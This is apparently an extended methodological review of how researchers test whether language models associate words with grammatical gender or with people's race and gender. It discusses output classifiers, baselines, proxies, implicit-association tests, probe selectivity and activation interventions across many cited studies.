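score = α + β × (noun's own gender) + γ × (share of training languages in which the concept is masculine)

with the noun's own gender coded as 1 for masculine and 0 for feminine. If β is clearly above zero, the description contains something connected with the noun's own gender that its usual gender in other languages doesn't explain. That could be a stereotype or a trace of form. Repeating the test with adjectives reduced to dictionary forms before translation would help to show which.

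One could compare the classifier with a lookup table that ignores the descriptions and gives each noun the most common gender of its concept in the nine training languages. For a language closely related to some of those nine, the table should easily beat the classifier, as the vote among French, Italian and Portuguese did for Spanish. That would show how much accuracy is possible without any bias in the adjectives, though it wouldn't by itself show that the classifier uses a lookup.

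Shuffling genders between concepts could measure how much of that accuracy the classifier actually achieves. The whole row of genders for "door" in the ten languages would go to "spoon", the row for "spoon" to "river", and so on, with swaps only between concepts that have nouns in the same languages. The languages would still agree with one another exactly as often as before, but gender would no longer have anything to do with meaning or with the adjectives. If a classifier retrained on the shuffled rows still transfers at 58%, it must be recognising concepts. The ordinary shuffle, which mixes the genders separately in each language, would miss the problem because it also destroys the agreement between languages.

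Other research already uses similar controls. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tested whether mechanisms for grammar, including the agreement of pronouns in gender, transfer between languages. Transfer exceeded the results for both random labels and unrelated grammatical phenomena. Results were mixed when the researchers compared transfer within a language family with transfer across all the languages.

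Mihaylov and Shtedritski note that all their languages are Indo-European. Arabic and Hebrew would be natural additions because they belong to a different family and have masculine and feminine nouns but no neuter. A researcher could train on the ten existing languages and test on Arabic, holding out concepts and removing loanwords. Success would rule out inheritance from a common Indo-European ancestor as the explanation. It could still come from rules that assign gender by meaning, which Veeman and colleagues' results suggest may hold across both families. The researcher would again look at the nouns that go against the usual gender.

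Only this last test requires new descriptions from the language model. The researchers could run the others on the adjectives they already have, but they report none of these tests.

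## What changes when the attribute belongs to people?

A researcher studying people can change "man" to "woman" in a prompt and keep the rest the same, so meaning is less of a confounder than it is for nouns. But the prompt often names the group, which creates a new difficulty. If a prompt asks for a description of an Asian woman, a response that follows it should contain something that suggests one, so a classifier should beat chance even if the model has no objectionable associations.

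### 2,700 imaginary people

Cheng and colleagues provided the early template for this kind of test. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered 15 groups, which combined five races or ethnicities (Asian, Black, Latine, Middle Eastern and White) with three genders (man, woman and nonbinary person). Each model answered six prompts 15 times for each group, which gave 1,350 descriptions per model.

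The researchers then removed pronouns and explicit terms for gender, race and ethnicity. They turned each description into a bag of words and trained *support vector machines*, classifiers that here add up a learned weight for each word, much as logistic regression does. Each separated one group from all the others, for example Asian from non-Asian. The researchers tested the classifiers on a fifth of the descriptions, and mean accuracy was 96% on GPT-4's descriptions and 92% on GPT-3.5's.

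The paper doesn't explain which accuracies went into these means. The researchers trained classifiers for race, for gender and for the 15 combined groups. If each accuracy is for a yes-or-no question, the majority baseline is very high, because most descriptions don't belong to any given group. If the researchers instead compared the classifiers' scores to assign each description to one group, guessing would have a low expected accuracy.

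| Attribute | Groups | Always answering "no" | Guessing among the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | 5 | 80% | 20% |
| Gender | 3 | 67% | 33% |
| Both combined | 15 | 93% | 7% |

Always answering "no" would score an average of 87% over all 23 yes-or-no questions, and both models' results are higher. But if the means cover only the 15 combined groups, the 92% for GPT-3.5 is slightly lower than the score from always answering "no".

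Even 96% accuracy is ambiguous for a combined group such as Asian women. The test set had 270 descriptions per model, 18 of them from each group, so 96% means about 11 mistakes. The classifier's balanced accuracy is 69% if all 11 were descriptions of Asian women that it missed, because it then found only 7 of 18, but 98% if all 11 were false alarms.

*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) contains a real case of this problem. Claude guessed people's race from their posts with 79% accuracy, but 79% of those people were White. It correctly identified the race of nearly all the White people and did little better than chance on every other group.

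The descriptions in *Marked Personas* were probably much easier to tell apart than that, judging by the words that distinguish them. But many of those words also give reason to doubt that high accuracy shows bias.

### What the cleaning leaves behind

"Middle" and "east" were among the ten most useful words for recognising GPT-3.5's Middle Eastern personas. The cleaning apparently removed "Middle-Eastern" but not "the Middle East", so the classifier could identify the group by name. This is a lexical artefact, like the gendered endings of Spanish adjectives, and removing a longer list of terms would fix it.

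*Proxies* are harder to deal with. A proxy indicates the group without naming it, as "blonde" and "pale" did for GPT-3.5's White personas. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested how well language models could guess job applicants' gender from résumés without names as proxies accumulated. With no personal details, the models' F1 score, averaged over the genders, was 0.47, which is about chance. Adding the languages the applicant spoke didn't change the score. Adding activities raised it to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86, and hobbies to 0.98.

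Text by human writers contains such clues too. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) used letters for applicants to a medical residency programme. The researchers replaced names and gendered pronouns with female ones throughout, and models still predicted the applicant's gender with 63% accuracy. Hiding the most telling words reduced this only to 60%. (The F1 score before that step was 57%, which suggests that the genders were unequally common and that 50% is too low a baseline.)

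With nouns, it is clear what a perfect cleaning would remove, because the ending of *bonita* has nothing to do with how a model describes houses. When the attribute belongs to people, the same word can both identify the group and be part of the bias. "Hijab" identifies a Middle Eastern woman almost as surely as a group term would. But if a model includes a hijab in nearly every description of a Middle Eastern woman, deleting the word hides the kind of pattern the researcher is looking for.

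Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) found another such case in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*. They asked five open models, in English, for self-descriptions and social media bios. Up to 10.5% of the answers for Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups. A classifier could easily exploit words like *mujer* ("woman"), so a researcher might want to remove them. But Lutz and colleagues consider the language switch itself a stereotype, because it treats Hispanic Americans as foreigners.

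It makes more sense to report accuracy in stages, first without group terms, then without words for appearance, then without words for religion or language. That would show how much each kind of word contributes to the accuracy, and readers could decide which kinds they object to.

### Reading the words

The classifiers were only a check on Cheng and colleagues' main method, which looks for the words that set a group apart. They compared each group with an "unmarked" one, meaning the group that American texts tend to treat as the default. For race this was White, and for gender it was men. For each word, they calculated a log-odds ratio and divided it by its standard error. In its usual form, the calculation is

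δ = log [(y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − log [(y₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

z = δ / √(1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α))

The word occurs y₁ times among the n₁ words about the group, and y₂ times among the n₂ words about the unmarked group. In the rest of the descriptions, the word occurs α times among α₀ words. Adding these counts keeps a rare word from looking important just because it happens to occur twice in one group and never in the other.

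Suppose each of the three sets of text has 10,000 words, and "petite" occurs 30 times in descriptions of Asian women, 5 times in those of the unmarked group, and 10 times in the rest. Then δ is 0.98 and z is 3.2, above the cut-off of 1.96. For a combined group such as Asian women, a word had to pass this test against both White personas and men.

Some words pass the cut-off by chance. If 2,000 words had no real link to a group, about 50 would still exceed 1.96 in a single comparison. That may be why "the" is on GPT-4's list for Middle Eastern personas.

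Other words on the lists reflect real but harmless differences. GPT-4's words for White personas include "or", "could", "might" and "vary", perhaps because it offered a choice of hair and eye colours. They also include "freckles" and "sunburn", which are reasonable words for describing pale skin. A classifier can use these words as readily as "petite" and "smooth", which were common in descriptions of Asian women. Cheng and colleagues connect those two words to Western media portrayals of Asian women as submissive.

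Comparing GPT-3.5's distinctive words for each group reveals a pattern that neither a single description nor a classifier's accuracy would show. The words for White personas included "good", and those for men included "friendly" and "casually". The words for other ethnic groups included "culture", "heritage" and "proud", and those for nonbinary people were mostly about gender itself. Cheng and colleagues argue that such text reduces people to their group.

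Counting known stereotypes would not have shown it either. Cheng and colleagues compared the models' text with descriptions that Black and White Americans had written in response to one of the same prompts. Using published lists of stereotypical traits, they found more stereotypes in the models' text. But the models used only the words on the list of stereotypes about Black people that weren't negative, such as "tall" and "athletic", and GPT-3.5 used words from that list more often for White personas than for Black ones.

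One objection to the comparison with unmarked groups is that the model may write about gender just because the prompt mentions that someone is nonbinary, as it might write about dentistry if the prompt mentioned that someone was a dentist. Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025), in *Unequal Voices*, controlled for this by also naming majority identities. They compared queer personas (such as a gay man) with unmarked ones (a man) and with personas explicitly marked as not queer (a cis man, meaning a man who isn't transgender). The prompts covered everyday situations, such as talking to a landlord or making holiday plans.

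They removed the identity terms and trained a classifier on word counts to sort the texts into the three groups. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and situation, the share of texts it recognised was higher for queer personas than for either of the other groups. So the mention of an identity can't be the whole explanation. (A classifier can also reach a high share for one group by choosing that group too often, so the rate of false alarms matters too.)

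Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that artefacts can easily influence classification, and they therefore compared topics as well as words. A program sorted the texts into topics, and they measured how far the mix of topics differed between two groups, P and Q, with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(*t*) log₂ [P(*t*)/M(*t*)] + ½ Σ Q(*t*) log₂ [Q(*t*)/M(*t*)]

The sums run over topics *t*, and M is the average of P and Q. When the groups are the same size, the result is exactly the mutual information between group and topic, so the difference in topics is measured in bits, as in the noun study. The queer personas differed significantly from both other groups. They talked more about pronouns and discrimination, and their conversations with doctors were disproportionately about sexual health or gender transition. In letters of recommendation, however, the topics were similar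 for all three groups.

### When the prompt only implies the group

A model might write differently if it had to infer the group. Lutz and colleagues compared nine kinds of prompt for the same 15 groups as *Marked Personas*, with "Hispanic" in place of "Latine". Some prompts named the group ("a Hispanic woman"), while others gave only a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). Some assigned the model a role directly, while others presented the same details as answers in an interview.

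Names and the interview format produced the fewest distinctive words in all five models, and the classifier's accuracy fell too. Fewer descriptions of Black personas mentioned "resilience" or "strength", and fewer descriptions of non-White personas mentioned "heritage" or "culture".

For names, this may just mean that the model didn't always recognise the group. One model portrayed "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", a surname chosen to suggest a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris. But many of the interview prompts stated race and gender outright, and the stereotyped words still became less common. The interview format also led some models to drop the role and answer as an AI assistant, however. Gemma 3 did this in up to 100% of answers for some combinations, and Lutz and colleagues excluded such answers.

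A name is also an imprecise cue. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) gives the example of Jean, a woman's name in English and a man's in French, and points out that one name can suggest gender, religion, region and ethnicity at once. If a classifier can tell descriptions of "Tyrone" from descriptions of "Hunter", the language model may be responding to race, class or age.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether different cues for the same group have the same effect on a model's answers. They asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice in 14.8 million prompts. They indicated the user's race through a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. For each cue, they measured how much the answers differed from the answers to a prompt with no cue.

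Answers to Black and White users changed in almost the same way when the cue was of the same kind (a correlation of 0.98), while answers to users of the same race changed much less alike when the cues differed (0.66). In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues favoured Black users and others favoured White users. Part of the 0.98 correlation is probably due to the format, since any extra line about the user may change an answer. But a researcher who used only names would have found almost no average racial difference, while one who used dialect or explicit labels would often have found one.

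Dialect can also bring out insults that explicit labels don't. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), models more often linked text in African American English with words like "lazy" and "stupid", and text with the same meaning in standard English with words like "intelligent" and "brilliant". By contrast, none of the distinctive words that Cheng and colleagues highlighted for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were negative. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) had models write in the dialect rather than judge it. Their texts contained stereotypes about Black people's upbringing but were more positive in tone than real texts. So a model may disparage a group when judging its members even if it flatters the group when writing as one of them.

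### A German résumé with the name removed

Leininger and colleagues ran the clearest recent test in which names imply the group. They combined each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 names, ten each for German men, German women, Turkish men and Turkish women. The first names were common among people born in 1985, and each man's surname was also used for one of the women, so surnames gave no clue to gender. This gave 1,200 combinations for each model, and any systematic difference between the groups had to come from the names.

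The models wrote a full résumé for each combination. The researchers then deleted the personal details and every mention of the name. They also neutralised gendered job titles, so *Beraterin* (female consultant) became *Berater*, and *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* (male and female specialist) became a single shared form. One classifier predicted the gender of the deleted name, and another predicted whether it was German or Turkish. Both attributes were evenly split, so guessing would score 50%.

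The classifiers could reliably tell men's résumés from women's for all the model families tested (GPT, Gemini and Qwen). The signal for Turkish or German origin was comparatively weak, which suggests that the models didn't often add Turkish to the languages section for applicants with Turkish names. That section stayed in the text, so the classifier should have picked up such a pattern.

The gender signal came from subtle differences in how the models used gender-neutral words with the same meaning. Merging *Fachmann* with *Fachfrau* can't remove every such difference, because German also has neutral alternatives such as *Fachkraft* (skilled worker). If a model called men *Fachmann* and women *Fachkraft*, the two words could remain distinct after cleaning. This would be a difference in wording and wouldn't show that the model portrays women as less skilled.

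A screening program trained on past hiring decisions could still do harm by learning to mark down *Fachkraft*, even though the résumé no longer contains a name. Leininger and colleagues recall that Amazon abandoned a screening system after it learned to penalise terms associated with women. Employers who rely on anonymous résumés already have a problem because a classifier can recover gender from them, whatever the words mean.

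A researcher could adapt cross-language transfer to test whether a model associates words with a group rather than with one particular cue. They could train a classifier on descriptions from prompts that state the group, then test it on descriptions from prompts that give only a person's name or dialect. If the classifier still beat chance, the association would be less likely to depend on the wording of the prompt.

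### From difference to harm

High accuracy can even be the goal. In *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, Helm and Dassori (2026) simulated 17 members of the committee that sets US interest rates. Each simulated member answered 30 questions about monetary policy, and a classifier predicted which member each answer came from. When the model could draw on three of the member's real statements, the classifier was right for 48% of the answers on average, against 5.9% by chance. Helm and Dassori treat this as a success, because a simulation of a particular central banker should sound like that person.

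Lutz and colleagues, by contrast, see little evidence that people's real self-descriptions can be told apart by race and gender alone, so they argue that a model's shouldn't be either. Training the same classifier on people's own self-descriptions could test this. If it scored far lower on those than on the model's descriptions, the model would be exaggerating the differences. If it scored about the same, the model might be reproducing real differences, though these could include stereotypes that people apply to themselves.

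Differences between groups are easier to judge on some tasks than on others. Tonneau and colleagues chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on race, such as whether an employer is breaking the law by not paying for overtime. Any consistent difference between groups is then an error for at least one of them. A request for a self-description has no right answer to compare the model's text with.

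Differences by institutional role are harder to judge. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* found no evidence that six models responded differently to library users by race, and only a minor difference by sex, in one model. But the models did adjust their formality and vocabulary to the user's role, such as student or professor. The researchers regard this as professional courtesy, which seems reasonable for a greeting. However, they also cite a study of human librarians in which professors and enrolled students often got more attentive service than outsiders. A difference by role could therefore also be unfair if it affects the help and not only the tone.

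Another approach is to start with a trait and see which group the model connects with it. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave five models completed personality questionnaires and asked them to invent a matching person, including gender and sexual orientation. By Bayes' rule,

P(group | traits) ∝ P(traits | group) × P(group)

so the invented groups reflect both the model's associations and how common it makes each group in general. Comparing two sets of traits separates the associations from the general frequency.

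With the original answers, GPT-4o made 29% of its people nonbinary. When the researchers changed the answers to give the highest possible score for "psychoticism", the share rose to 89%. GPT-3.5 stayed below 1% in both cases. Amidei and colleagues worry that models may be treating minority identities as pathological. But despite its name, the scale largely measures disregard for convention, and one of its questions is whether marriage is old-fashioned. The share of people GPT-4o made politically progressive also rose, from 35% to 98%. It may have associated being nonbinary with being unconventional rather than with mental illness, though that is also a stereotype.

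Evidence of harm to people is scarcer. Cheng and colleagues cite research that links the ideal of the "strong Black woman" to psychological distress. That research concerns an ideal that women encounter throughout their lives, and it doesn't measure the added effect of reading a model's descriptions. The argument that such text does harm is plausible, especially when a model produces it in large quantities, but the classifier supports it only by showing that the pattern exists.

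### Grammatical gender in pictures of people

*Beyond Content*, the study of image generators, involves both grammatical gender and people's gender. The researchers used three models to generate 28,800 images from 200 words that describe people, then had other models classify the sex of the person in each image.

Masculine words had a much larger effect than feminine words. Averaged over five languages and three models, masculine words raised the share of men from about 23% in English to 74%, while feminine words raised the share of women only from about 35% to 38%. (The abstract gives the English figure for women as 28%, but the detailed results average about 35%.) Compared with Chinese, which also lacks grammatical gender, feminine words raised the share of women by 18 points. With DALL-E 3, feminine German words reduced the share of women from 53% to 25%. The researchers suspect that efforts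 to reduce bias in English had already raised the share of women there, but they can't confirm it.

An output classifier would have made this effect look small. Suppose a classifier predicts a word's grammatical gender using only the sex of the person in the picture. For the gendered prompts, it would get 74% of the masculine words and 38% of the feminine words right, a balanced accuracy of 56%, which looks like a weak association. For the English translations of the same words, it would score only 29%, because the researchers chose words whose gender goes against the stereotype. The gendered prompts therefore raised the score by 27 points, although other gendered words in those prompts may have caused some of the increase.

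## Does a pattern in the text show what the model has stored?

A language model has no list of adjectives filed under each noun. It has *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and it uses them to compute new activations for every prompt. The claim that a model has "stored" an association between gender and "sturdy" can therefore mean several things:

- The model has a stable tendency to write "sturdy" more often about masculine nouns, under many prompts and settings.
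- Its activations contain readable information, so that someone with access to them could predict a noun's gender.
- It has an internal link from gender to words. Changing only the part of its activations that represents gender would change how likely it is to write "sturdy".

An output classifier can support the claim that the model has a stable tendency if researchers vary the conditions. A positive result also implies that the activations carry at least as much information about gender as the text does, because the model computes the text from them. But this adds little, since a model that writes *el puente* must already represent the noun's gender. The classifier can't establish an internal link between the noun's gender and the choice of adjective, because the meaning of *puente* could lead the model to write "sturdy" even if gender had no effect.

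Mihaylov and Shtedritski write that the models learned these associations from words that occur together in text. This is plausible, but they did not examine the training text or the models' activations.

### One prompt or many

The noun study used one prompt design with the same two worked examples throughout. The pattern also appeared when the experiment was repeated with Llama-2, so it isn't peculiar to Mistral, but it could still depend on the prompt.

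Besides reversing the examples, a researcher could generate lists from several prompts, train the classifier on lists from one prompt, and have it predict the gender of new nouns from lists made with another. If the classifier scores 62% when the prompt stays the same, a score of 61% across prompts would suggest a stable tendency, while 53% would mean that most of the pattern was specific to the original prompt.

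Sampling settings also need to be varied, since they moved the accuracy of Leininger and colleagues' résumé classifier by about two points. The language of the request can vary too. A prompt could ask in English for English adjectives that describe the Spanish word *puente*, which would keep the gendered noun and make translation unnecessary. If accuracy then fell to chance, the model might still have a stable tendency that appears only when it writes in Spanish.

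### What direct questions miss

A model may have an association even if a classifier fails to detect it. Research on stereotypes of people shows how much the result can depend on the task.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, began with existing tests that look for bias fairly directly. Some of the questions described two people without giving enough information to choose between them, and GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. The researchers then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a more indirect task, adapted from a psychological test of how quickly people pair words. The prompt listed words such as "physics" and "literature" and asked the model to write "boy" or "girl" after each one. They scored each response as follows:

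score = (share of "girl" words that fit the stereotype) + (share of "boy" words that fit it) − 1

In one response, GPT-4 paired "girl" with seven subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and "boy" with seven, five of them in science and mathematics. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43, on a scale from −1 to 1. One such response is weak evidence, because random choices for 14 subjects would give scores with a standard deviation of about 0.27. But across many prompts, the researchers found biases for 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested.

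The models also made biased choices between people. When GPT-4 had to assign a wedding workshop and a management workshop to a married couple, Julia and Ben, it tended to give Julia the wedding workshop. Questions about one person at a time revealed less bias. GPT-4 agreed 91% of the time that female students should study science, and 100% of the time that they should study humanities.

Bai and colleagues also report that a one-point increase in GPT-4's association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But they calculated this from prompts that contained both tasks, so some of the relationship could exist because the word pairs the model had just written influenced its decision.

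They also compared the scores with biases in word embeddings. The correlation was 0.36 for individual prompts and 0.72 when they averaged the prompts for each stereotype. They couldn't access GPT-4's own embeddings, so they used two separate OpenAI embedding models. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about GPT-4's internals.

### How later training changes the answer

After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers usually train it further to be helpful and to avoid offensive answers. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after this training. When asked directly whether "black" was related to things such as guilt or weapons, the model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time before the training and 8.1% after it. In an indirect task, where the model had to assign "black" and "white" to such words, the share of biased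 answers rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random answers would have been biased 50% of the time.

A researcher who asked only direct questions would have concluded that later training had nearly eliminated the association. But it isn't clear that the indirect task measured an association with people. When Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the biased share fell to 38.5%, below the level expected by chance. When they stated that the words were colours, the share was 93.6%, almost the same as without the statement.

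The researchers conclude that the trained model treats "black" and "white" as colours in the indirect task, so its training to be cautious about race has no effect. Their results fit this explanation, but they also fit a less worrying one. Revolvers are often black, and English has long used "black" for gloomy or wicked things, so some of the 91.4% may have nothing to do with race. A high score on an indirect test therefore needs as much scrutiny as a high classifier accuracy.

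### The same weights, a different score

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word-pairing test for 15 stereotypes with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They ran each test 50 times and got these average scores:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
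|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The GPT comparison is between two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. For Claude, the researchers changed only a setting, and its score fell by about 70%. Its weights stayed the same, so the associations in them can't have changed. The changes for Gemini and Llama were too small to be statistically significant.

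Apsel and Jones found no corresponding reduction for words without a social meaning. "Cause", for example, is neutral but often appears near words such as "damage" and "illness", and models associate it with bad things. Associations between grammatical gender and adjectives may be more like these associations than like racial stereotypes. Developers also have little reason to train a model not to call bridges elegant, so later training is less likely to hide an association with nouns than one with people.

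Other reasons for a false negative apply equally to nouns. The classifier may be too weak, as the neural network was for the library replies, or the language model may be too small. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, which used the word-pairing test on medical topics, reports an average score of 0.47 for DeepSeek-Chat but only 0.22 for Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model. Bai and colleagues also found larger biases in larger models. A failed noun experiment on a small model would therefore be weak evidence about a large one.

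Finally, adjectives may not reveal an association the model has stored. A model could describe bridges identically in Spanish and German but make a talking bridge a man in a Spanish story and a woman in a German one. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly cautions against treating neutral-seeming output as the absence of bias. A negative result is most useful when the researcher also reports how large an association would have to be for the test to detect it. Researchers can find this out by planting a known association in some of the lists and checking whether the classifier detects it.

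### What a representation probe adds

A representation probe is a natural next step after a negative result because it can find information that never reaches the text. But it can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the property it is meant to detect.

Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, trained probes to predict the gender of nouns for people from a model's representations of Spanish sentences, with accuracy above 90%. They then added a copy of each sentence with the gender switched, so that *el programador talentoso* (the talented programmer, male) became *la programadora talentosa* (female). They did this even when the result was odd, such as a man giving birth to six babies. With the copies included, accuracy fell to around 60%, which suggests that the probes had relied on what the sentences were about.

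The size of the fall may exaggerate the point, because the majority baseline probably fell too. About 81% of the nouns in the original training sentences were masculine, so the baseline was probably about 81%. With the copies included, it is 50%.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may also learn the answers itself, even if the model hasn't organised its activations by gender. *Puente* is always masculine, so a probe that recognises the word can memorise its label. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" a verb without using information about its role in the sentence.

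Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. A *control task* gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. The labels mean nothing, so the only way to predict them is to memorise which word has which label. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on the real labels and on the random ones, then calculates its *selectivity*:

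selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a probe predicts the gender of Spanish nouns in sentences, and 80% of the nouns in the test sentences also appeared in training. For the control task, a coin flip decides each noun's label. A probe that memorised every label would get that 80% right and half of the remaining 20% by luck, so it would score 90%. If it scored 95% on the real genders, its selectivity would be only 5 points. A simpler probe that scored 94% on the real genders and 65% on the random labels would have a selectivity of 29 points. Its success would be better evidence about the model, despite its slightly lower accuracy.

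The effect was just as strong in the original experiment, where the probes labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A simple linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking that layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the network's selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

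A model's layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify individual words.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks as a comparison because they don't resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.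 The paper questions the assumption that activations can't help with random labels, since activations identify words, which is what a control task requires.

So low selectivity is better treated as a warning than as a refutation. Barez and colleagues take it to mean that we can't tell whether the probe used the property or something else. Even high selectivity doesn't show that the model uses the information when it chooses words.

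### Random labels for an output classifier

In the noun study, each noun had one combined description, which was in either the training set or the test set. Memorising a random label for *puente* during training would not help on the test set, because *puente* would not appear there. A classifier trained on random labels should score about 50% on average, and repeating the training and scoring many times with new random labels is the permutation test.

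Random labels are more informative if they keep some structure that the classifier might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a model's internal state at some point in its reasoning would help it answer a question directly. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control gave all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke the link between labels and individual states.

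All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on labels shuffled within positions. The average difference in area under the curve (AUC) was 0.284 for the Llama model and 0.263 for the Qwen model, so the probes detected something beyond position.

For nouns, a useful control shuffles genders only among words that name the same kind of thing. Suppose half the nouns are fruits, of which 80% are feminine, and half are tools, of which 70% are masculine. A classifier that only tells fruits from tools will score 75%. If it is retrained after the genders are shuffled within each group, it will still score about 75%. Its selectivity is therefore about zero, even though an ordinary permutation test would find a strong result. If the classifier scored 80% on the real genders, the extra five points would come from something other than the difference between fruits and tools.

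That something could still be a finer distinction of meaning, such as the one between citrus fruits and berries. Smaller categories would help to rule this out, but each category needs at least two nouns to shuffle.

### A direction for grammatical gender

Xiao and Li (2026) looked for grammatical gender inside models. They used 5,988 Spanish and 5,998 French nouns for inanimate things, half masculine and half feminine in each language. They put each noun into ten neutral sentence templates and took its embedding from the last layer of the model. For each language, they tested one model built for that language and two multilingual ones.

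Their simplest method averages the embeddings of all the masculine nouns, does the same for the feminine ones, and subtracts one average from the other:

d = average(masculine) − average(feminine)

The result is a direction along which the two groups differ. To remove gender from a noun's embedding *e*, they subtract the part that lies along *d*:

e′ = e − [(e·d)/(d·d)] d

They then measured how much of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns each method removed. Averaged over all their set-ups, the simple method removed 93%, compared with 77% and 44% for two methods that look for the best boundary between the groups. They also wanted to keep the difference between men and women, so they checked pairs of occupation words such as *actor* and *actriz* (actress). The simple method preserved 82% of that difference.

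The simple method's success is not very surprising, because subtracting *d* makes the averages of the two groups identical in every direction, at least for the nouns used to calculate *d*. If the gap is a difference between averages, the method will almost certainly close it. Individual embeddings could still reveal gender in other ways, as they did when Gonen and colleagues tried a similar subtraction in Italian.

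The paper is also unclear about what the researchers measured. Two of its formulas describe what remained along *d* after removing everything along *d*. That is always zero, for occupations as well as objects, so it can't produce the 82%. Another passage describes measuring the gap along a separate direction for male and female meaning, which would better explain the results.

Xiao and Li conclude that neutral templates yield better gender directions than sentences from Wikipedia. The templates removed slightly more of the gap between nouns. But on their main score, which also measures how well the method preserves occupations, Wikipedia sentences did better in three of the six combinations of language and model.

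The templates also make it harder to tell what a model has stored. The researchers adjusted articles and other words to agree with each noun, so the direction may partly represent the difference between *el* and *la*. They also used only the last layer, although Schröter and Basirat found more gender information in the middle-to-upper layers of one model. The study is evidence that information about gender can be read from the models, but because the models generated no descriptions, it can't show that this information affects the adjectives they produce. The researchers leave causal tests to future work.

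### Changing the gender signal

The direct way to test for an internal link is to alter the model's gender signal as it runs and see whether its adjectives change. Researchers already do this for grammar. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an experiment that used a probe to find the activations representing whether a subject was singular or plural. Adjusting those activations made the model better at choosing the right verb form, so the model must have been using them.

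*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* did something similar with pronouns. After "James lied because", a model tends to continue with "he", and after "Mary lied because", with "she". The researchers searched for a single direction *a* in the activations that controls this choice. If *h* is the list of activations for the James sentence, *s* is the list for the Mary sentence, and *a* has length 1, the altered activations are

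h′ = h + (s·a − h·a) a

This replaces the amount of *a* in the James sentence with the amount in the Mary sentence and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if *h* is (3, 1), *s* is (−2, 5) and *a* is (1, 0), then *h*′ is (−2, 1). Such changes shifted the models' preference between "he" and "she", and directions learned in one language also worked in others. But these sentences were about named people, and the researchers measured pronouns rather than descriptions.

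As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this kind of test for the adjectives that models use to describe inanimate nouns. Amini and colleagues ran a similar test on nouns for people. They hid an adjective in each Spanish sentence, switched the noun's gender, and compared the probabilities that a model gave to 30 adjectives. They added together the masculine and feminine forms of each adjective, so endings couldn't produce the result. *Hermoso/hermosa* (beautiful) was more likely with feminine nouns and *racional* (rational) with masculine ones. This is good evidence that gender affects the model's adjectives for people. But switching *programador* to *programadora* (programmer) also changes the person described from a man to a woman, and the method can't be used on an inanimate noun like *puente* (bridge), which has no feminine form.

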